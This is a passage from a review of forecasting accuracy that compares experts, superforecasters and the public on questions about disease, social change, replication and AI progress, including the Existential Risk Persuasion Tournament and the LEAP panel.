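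Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to score the real specialists in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They drew 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports written by analysts considered among the most expert on each topic. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The same questions were also on the analysts' prediction market, whose probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome than those estimates. That is roughly the difference between giving 70% and 59% to something that then happens.

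Mandel re-analysed the data and found that the readers' own opinions had influenced the forecasts they extracted from the reports. Readers whose personal forecasts were inaccurate also extracted inaccurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Their personal forecasts, made alone before they opened a report, had an average Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the whole market and 0.252 for the probabilities they extracted from the reports. The conversion from words to numbers evidently went wrong, so despite the broad crowd's apparent win over the specialists, the study is weak evidence of what the specialists believed.

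A better test would need the specialists' own probabilities, which mostly don't exist. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their estimates. The analysts' prediction market lost its funding in 2020.

### Diseases and a war

Arb searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In most of these studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to make a good group forecast.

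The best evidence outside politics concerns infectious disease. Hypermind, a forecasting company, compared experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both on 217 disease forecasting problems. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the experts, and the people who were both were the most accurate. Leech and Yagudin caution that the experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their profession, and the forecasters' lead over typical experts could be larger. Still, 3% is only a tenth of the famous 30% figure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus also beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths.

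The generalists have also made some bad forecasts. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, and later "very high". Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February 2022, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. This is one event, and the agencies presumably had information that amateurs couldn't get, but governments most want warning of events like this.

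### Selected generalists and ordinary volunteers

Replacing experts with superforecasters makes sense only if the superforecasters are clearly better, and there is little evidence that they are. Adding them to a panel can help even if they are only as accurate as the experts. Averaging two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts reduces the expected squared error unless their errors are identical. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected squared error falls by a quarter. In the fairer comparisons, the two groups are about equally accurate, so on questions like the tournament's, adding forecasters with good records should improve a panel of experts.

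Leech and Yagudin emphasise that such forecasters also have public, numerical records, while experts have degrees and publications, which are weak evidence of forecasting skill. A policymaker may therefore have to choose between the best forecasters and an average expert, even in a field where the best expert would forecast better than any of them. The disease study suggests looking for experts who also have a forecasting record. Expertise may help more in very technical fields, and Arb thinks machine learning could be one of them.

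These findings don't apply to unselected volunteers. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were a highly educated group before it ranked them, and in Goldstein's comparison their plain average still did worse than the analysts' market. Their advantage appeared only when the project gave more weight to people with better past accuracy. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), finding such people takes thousands of forecasters answering hundreds of questions over several years. In a later US tournament, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that intelligence tests are a useful substitute at the start, but past accuracy becomes the better guide as the record grows.

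An organiser who invited 20 people at random from the project's own pool would have had about a one in three chance of getting at least one superforecaster. Without a record of scored forecasts, the organiser would not have known which person it was.

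## When do ordinary members of the public forecast as well as experts?

A group of lay participants may include a few gifted forecasters, but most will be ordinary. Such groups have matched experts on some questions and done far worse on others. They do best when a question concerns things they see in daily life, the answer is a familiar kind of quantity and the event isn't extremely unlikely.

### Deaths and infections in a pandemic

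In April 2020, a few weeks into the UK's first COVID-19 lockdown, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK lay people for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Everyone answered four questions about the situation at the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Some lay people found the instructions hard to follow, so the researchers mainly compared the experts with the quarter of lay people who did best on a numeracy test.

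Each cell below shows a group's median forecast and, in brackets, the share of its members whose range contained the outcome. The death count is official, and the other three outcomes are later estimates.

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
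| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |

The public did only a little worse than the experts at forecasting deaths, and both groups' forecasts were far too low. The gap was much bigger on the other questions. The typical lay person's forecast of infections was about 25 times too low, and their estimate of the virus's UK fatality rate was more than three times too high. Those two mistakes partly cancel in a forecast of deaths. The daily death toll was also in the news, while nobody had a reliable count of infections. So the public probably came close to the experts on deaths partly because the number was familiar and partly through luck.

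A well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, the numerate lay people's 0.7 and all lay people's 0.5. The experts were overconfident, but the public was much more so.

Adding lay people to this expert group would mostly have made its forecasts worse. On three of the four questions, the lay median missed in the same direction as the expert median, but by more, so giving it any weight would have increased the error. The exception was the UK fatality rate, where the experts were slightly too low and the public much too high. A weight of up to about 15% on the lay median would have reduced the error there, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which question would be the exception.

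Recchia and colleagues recruited their 140 experts through social media. Of these, 65 were statisticians and only 19 were epidemiologists, and most presumably answered without running a model. They were not the country's leading authorities on epidemics, but they still forecast a good deal better than non-experts. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a similar, smaller-scale finding that in March 2020 UK health workers forecast the pandemic better than other people did, although both groups badly underestimated it.

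Volunteers who submit forecasts regularly may do about as well as experts. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two COVID-19 projects, one covering Germany and Poland and the other the UK, in which the combined forecasts of human participants were more accurate than mathematical models for cases but less accurate for deaths. The pattern was the same when the researchers included only self-declared experts. This suggests that the non-experts neither produced the group's advantage on cases nor caused its disadvantage on deaths, but people who volunteer to forecast an epidemic every week are hardly typical of the public.

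### A year of social change

The public did better against social scientists. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that invited teams of researchers to predict 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarisation, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and made forecasts for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. A sample of 802 US residents saw the same data and answered the same questions.

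Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the lay sample. They did better on four of the 12 measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of the stereotype that careers are for men. A further statistical test found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction, and its results favoured no difference for eight measures.

On six of the twelve measures, the public's and the scientists' average forecasts were nearly the same, and most were well off. Both groups tended to start from the last few months of data, which came from before or just at the start of the pandemic, so they missed the changes that followed. Adding the public to the scientists would have made little difference on those measures.

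The scientists also had trouble beating simple methods. The collaborative compared their forecasts with the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes of the size seen before. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures.

A second tournament began in November 2020, with 120 teams and six more months of data. The scientists' errors were considerably smaller than in the first. They beat all three simple methods on five measures, but did significantly worse than the straight line on political polarisation. The collaborative didn't survey the public again, so the tie between scientists and lay people comes from the early months of a pandemic, when past data were a poor guide. It is unknown whether the public would have matched the scientists once the new data arrived.

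Some scientists did better than others:

- Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the subject, if a member had entered a forecasting tournament before, or if the team combined several disciplines.
- Teams that used the past data were more accurate than teams that relied on theory or intuition, as about half of them did.
- Among statistical models, simple ones beat complicated ones.
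- A team's confidence in its forecast had no relation to its accuracy.

Only two team characteristics, experience in previous tournaments and the use of simple models, had effects that the Forecasting Collaborative considered more than negligible, and each explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy. But the use of data matters most for the comparison with the public. Scientists who relied on theory or intuition alone were not significantly better than lay people, while those who modelled the data were moderately better. Organisers who want a social scientist's forecast should probably ask how the scientist arrived at it before asking about credentials.

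### Experiments and elections

Experts can also do badly in their own field because they believe in it too much. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists were no more accurate than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and were often less accurate. They overestimated how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings hold up, an error most of the profession seems to share. Outsiders have less of a stake in the field's success, but Bowen's data don't show whether their predictions are any less biased.

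*Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which lay people read short descriptions of studies and predicted which would replicate, meaning that repeating the study would give the same result. They were right 59% of the time. When they also saw the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the original data supported the claim, with an explanation in words, they were right 67% of the time. For comparison, in several large replication projects, surveys of researchers had an average accuracy of 66%, and prediction markets 73%.

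Lay people who were given the statistical evidence were about as accurate as surveyed researchers. The comparison is rough because the groups judged different sets of studies, and the share of studies that replicate varies a lot. In one project it was only 36%, so a person who answered "no" every time would have been right 64% of the time. The public's accuracy rose by eight percentage points when somebody supplied and explained the statistical evidence, so part of experts' apparent advantage may be knowing which number to look at.

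The gap between non-experts and experts was wider on a more complicated task. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* reports on 223 people recruited at the University of Auckland, who forecast the results of such a study. Their median squared error was 0.28, compared with 0.09 for a group of researchers. Many participants' forecasts had almost no correlation with the results, but a second cluster of participants had correlations about as high as those of most researchers.

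Averaging the first answers of the 116 people in one branch of the experiment reduced the squared error to 0.13. That is less than half the typical participant's error, but still higher than the error of a typical researcher working alone.

Elections suit lay forecasters better. When researchers ask voters whom they expect to win, the answers often pick the winner more reliably than the voters' own voting intentions do. One likely reason is that people know something about how their relatives, colleagues and neighbours plan to vote, so each answer draws on information about several voters. The comparison is with ordinary polls, not with political scientists, and the advantage would shrink if voters simply repeated polls they had seen in the news.

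Questions about elections and simple psychology experiments concern how people behave, which everyone has watched for years. They have two or three possible answers, none of them very unlikely. People also draw on different experiences to answer them, so their mistakes differ. The COVID-19 questions about infections and fatality rates had almost none of these features, and neither do many questions about AI, since few people have any intuition about benchmark scores.

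### One in 15 million

The public's answers are least reliable when the probability might be tiny. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to an account by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. These graduates were better educated than the public at large.

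The first results looked good for lay judgement, as the graduates' median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, it was 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he first thought the organisers might have learned as much by asking random people on the internet.

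The organisers then asked the same group again, but first showed them the probabilities of other events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median forecast for human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

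Nothing had happened to make extinction so much less likely, so at least one of the two sets of answers is a poor measure of what people believed. The organisers changed both the answer format and the list of examples, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. They also asked the same people twice, and some may have taken the second survey as a hint that their first answer was too high.

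The format alone could have lowered the answers. Few people would think to write 0.0000067%, which is 1 in 15 million expressed as a percentage. People also generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might be content with "1%" but feel that "1 in 100" is far too high, and choose a much larger X. However, that research concerns how people react to numbers they are given, and it's unclear whether the effect on numbers they produce themselves could be anywhere near this large.

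There is more direct evidence that the examples affected people's answers. In later work, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people simply chose the lowest number still on it. Karger suggests that these people may have had no idea what such small probabilities mean, or may have been using whatever number the list offered to say that the risk was very low. Either way, they took their number from the list, so the examples probably caused a good part of the drop. Finding out how much would require a cleaner experiment that randomly assigned people to four groups, asking for a percentage or a 1-in-X answer, each with and without examples.

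Lower forecasts aren't necessarily less accurate. Karger suspects that most people can't tell one in a million from one in 10,000 without help, and tested this on Rodriguez during their interview. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of a person in the US dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the chance of dying from lightning. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. The example helped a lot, but lightning is a fairly similar risk with a fairly similar probability. For human extinction, nobody knows which examples are similar.

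The experts' and superforecasters' estimates, 6% and 1%, may also depend on the format. When the interview came out in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second version of the question on them. People who work with probabilities, or who already had a considered view, would presumably move less. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) notes that estimates of tiny probabilities have long been known to be unstable. People mostly treat such chances as zero, but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. The institute plans to test ways of asking on unlikely events whose true frequency is known, such as lightning deaths, and then use the best method for events like extinction. It is uncertain whether that method would carry over, because there is no record of extinctions to check the estimates against.

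Opinions about such risks can also shift a good deal in a single evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised objections in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. The surveys asked how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

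Before the talk, the 15 people who knew least, having heard only a little about the subject, gave estimates much like everyone else's. Afterward, their estimates changed the most: nine raised theirs and none lowered it. This group's confidence also rose the most. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study, so the exact figures mean little for the wider public. But an organiser who asks lay people for the probability of an AI catastrophe will normally have to brief them first, and the answer may depend heavily on who gives the briefing.

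## How well have experts, superforecasters and the public forecast AI itself?

All three groups have mostly underestimated AI. In the one large tournament with scored results, subject experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters, and a sample of the public was much less accurate than either group across all subjects. In newer surveys, superforecasters have moved closer to the experts, but AI has already surpassed many of both groups' forecasts.

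### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held this tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The organisers asked about human extinction and about nearer-term questions, such as how well AI would do on certain tests and what clean hydrogen would cost. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

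Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put experts and superforecasters in separate online teams, and later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Everyone could revise their own forecasts after the debates. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper that uses the results.

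Rewarding accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. So for dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast, and those whose predictions are closest score highest. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments.

The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format in their comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and replies that often took more than a week, by which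 time the person had forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast.

According to the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were probably more interested in AI risk than most of their colleagues, so the results may apply less well to experts in general.

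Because persuasion failed, the two groups' forecasts stayed far enough apart for researchers studying mixed panels to see what happens when an organiser averages them.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

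Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. The fairer comparisons in world politics also found nearly equal accuracy.

The educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. That is roughly the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles of a normal distribution. Some of the gap may reflect effort, since the public filled in a survey while tournament participants spent weeks on the questions. The figure also seems to describe individuals, so it doesn't show how the median of the public's answers would have scored.

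The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the tournament's groups. An organiser with ten forecasters of either kind would therefore lose more accuracy by using only one forecaster's answer than by choosing the less accurate kind.

Even so, the combined forecast did not beat a simple rule that extends the recent trend. It did somewhat better than a rule that assumes nothing will change, though the evidence for that is weak. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept moving slowly. Such questions favor simple rules, and a different set might not. Still, a panel is an expensive way to answer these questions if it can't beat the trend rule, particularly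 now that AI systems forecast about as well as professionals. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by an insignificant margin.

### Four surprises in AI

The groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. The institute looked at how much probability each group had given to four AI results that actually happened. Three were scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

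| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.35% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.45% |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Average Brier score | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The last column and the last row are calculations that treat each result as a yes-or-no event. For the olympiad, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. An equal average of the two forecasts is 5.45%, which scores (0.0545 − 1)² = 0.894, so adding the superforecasters to the experts would have made the forecast worse.

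Both groups' forecasts were far too low, and the superforecasters' were even lower, so giving them any weight moved the mixture further from the truth. The two groups also disagreed too little for averaging to cancel much of the error. The average of their scores is 0.895, and the mixture's score is only 0.001 lower because of the spread between their forecasts.

The four results are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be, because they all reflect AI getting better at reasoning and answering questions much faster than people expected in 2022. Anyone who expected slow progress would have missed on all four. The AI experts were also a small group, with only about 30 on the questions about AI risk, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute.

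An earlier contest had a similar result, though. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Hypermind's superforecasters missed by the widest margin, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when the machine-learning researchers had improved. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join. Generalists were therefore among both the best and the worst forecasters, and a forecaster's label was a poor guide to accuracy, even on AI.

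### Hydrogen and the direction of the error

The superforecasters' caution made their forecast more accurate than the experts' on another technology, green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. The tournament asked what a kilogram would cost in 2024. The median expert said $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Averaging the expert and superforecaster medians gives $4.00, which is $3.50 too low, while the experts alone were $4.00 too low. Averaging therefore cuts the squared error by almost a quarter, from 16 to 12.25. The superforecasters alone would have done better, with a squared error of 9.

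The results for carbon capture were similar. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

In both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. AI then progressed faster than either group expected, so the experts were closer, while green technology progressed more slowly, so the superforecasters were closer. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come more from general optimism about technology than from a better understanding of AI, which is hard to rule out with so few questions. Experts may also have known things about AI research that made their optimism reasonable, but hydrogen experts presumably knew their field well too, and they were still too optimistic.

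The superforecasters may have been cautious because they are trained to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Most technologies fall short of predictions of rapid change, so this is a good habit, but it works badly when the thing being forecast really is speeding up.

An organiser who added superforecasters to a panel of technologists in 2022 would in effect have been assuming that the technologists were overestimating progress. That assumption was right for hydrogen and wrong for AI, and the organiser could not have known this from the panel's answers.

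### A monthly panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, gives a more recent comparison. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds. On many questions, they give a range as well as a central estimate, so the organisers can later check accuracy and overconfidence.

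The panel's experts usually expect the most progress, superforecasters slightly less and the public least. In the first round, the median expert thought AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median member of the public said 50%. In one exception, superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

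Some members of the public may click through a survey without thinking. To check for this, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain why the public expects slower change, and screening the public for forecasting skill would not have led it to predict much faster AI progress.

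Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers also gave much the same answers, perhaps because they read the same material. If their forecasts are this similar, adding economists to a panel of computer scientists won't move its median much.

Individual experts disagreed widely, however. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. On some questions, choosing a different expert would have changed the forecast far more than replacing the experts with the public.

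One of the panel's best-known results is partly a forecast of other people's opinions. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked which scenario the panel's members would say, in 2030, had come closest to reality. Experts gave the rapid scenario 23% on average. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how the institute had reported the question, and the institute changed the wording.

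### The panel's forecasts and what happened next

The institute doesn't seem to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel, so the groups have to be compared question by question. The table below shows some of the median forecasts that can now be checked against events.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
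| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | Experts 10%, the other groups similar | Two problems solved by November 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
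| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

Todd, a member of the panel, collected several of these outcomes in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. This ranking is one person's interpretation of selected questions, and Todd had publicly argued for fast progress, but the individual misses are large enough to be clear without it.

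On FrontierMath, adding the public would have made the experts' forecast less accurate. AI reached 94% more than three years before the deadline, 19 percentage points above the experts' median forecast of 75%. An equal average of the experts and the public would have been 62.5%, or 31.5 points too low. The 23% of experts who had expected AI to reach at least 90% by 2030 were right.

The programming result is less reliable. The experts expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it published the survey that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the 2030 figure within weeks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at that level, so 33% means five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

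### A problem worth a million dollars

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These problems are seven mathematical questions chosen in 2000, each with a prize of a million dollars. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

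In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a proof made with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. A 10% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.81.

Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar median forecasts at every date and made similar errors, so no mixture of the three groups would have been noticeably more accurate than any one of them.

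Forecasts varied much more among the experts. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. The pessimists dismissed such company claims or didn't mention them. They cited the low base rate, with only one problem solved in 25 years, and argued that current AI could recombine known techniques but not invent the new concepts such problems need. One mathematician among the respondents contrasted olympiad problems, which have known methods and which gifted students work on for an afternoon, with problems that can take up a whole career.

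Some forecasts may have been low because of the rules rather than the mathematics. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, and many pessimists thought this made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. Others interpreted "substantially assist" strictly. The medians don't show how many people were wrong about mathematics and how many were following the rules closely, though the pessimists' other arguments suggest that many were wrong about mathematics.

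### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in which panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

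The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

The experts' and superforecasters' predictions seem to have roughly followed a trend line. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar long-run pace, with METR's 50% horizon doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. But progress had sped up, so forecasters had to choose between the old trend and the new one. Todd's early forecasts were often about halfway between the two, which he thinks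 is the main reason they were too slow.

Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, made the same mistake with better information. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, deliberately going above the trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that the forecast was already "much too conservative".

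The final figure for 2026 will be hard to determine. METR has few very long tasks, and staff often had to guess how long a human would need to complete them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Todd had forecast an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of the year and in October thought this was on track. If his forecast is right, all three of the panel's medians were too low by almost half, and the half-hour difference between the groups is small by comparison.

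The groups' forecasts differ more for longer tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon keeps growing at the old pace from just over three hours in spring 2026, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. If the trend holds even roughly, the superforecasters' forecast will be the closest and the public's will be about a decade too late.

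Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's wider effects more than experts or the public have. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters started lower, at 7.50 against the experts' 7.86, and by 2026 they had closed about half of the gap. Leaving superforecasters off a 2026 panel because of their 2022 record would therefore correct for a bias that had since shrunk.

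Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The groups underestimated what AI can do and how much money its makers earn. Economists and ordinary workers may have more to add on how quickly the rest of the economy changes, though the panel hasn't run long enough to show it.

### Does short-run accuracy say who is right about the long run?

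Participants who were more accurate on the tournament's first 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about long-run risks. The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their long-run estimates. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust higher or lower estimates for 2100.

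People who disagreed about the distant future often agreed about the near one, which is one reason outcomes in 2025 can't settle much between them. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

The superforecasters' underestimates of AI do give some reason to raise their estimate of the risk, and their own answers suggest by how much. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, while the same people had put extinction from AI at 0.225% without it. The experts went from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters accepted that AI would come quickly, they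 would still be six times less worried than the experts. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and test scores can't resolve that. (The two surveys defined extinction slightly differently, and both sets of numbers may depend on the format of the question, as the public's did.)

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, was meant to help with such questions, on the theory that people who understand others' views also judge the future well. The best scorers did give lower estimates of catastrophe. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088% and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, against 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another,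 which may just mean that they are a small community who talk a lot. Superforecasters were also more sceptical of fast progress, and on AI that scepticism has so far been wrong.

The next batch of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

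## Does acting out a scenario change who is accurate?

In experiments by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, students who acted out real disputes correctly predicted the outcomes twice as often as strategy specialists who thought about the same disputes alone. This suggests that when an exercise has to predict behaviour, the method can matter more than the participants' expertise. However, scenarios can also mislead, because people who imagine many possible futures in detail tend to give each one too high a probability.

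### Eight disputes in disguise

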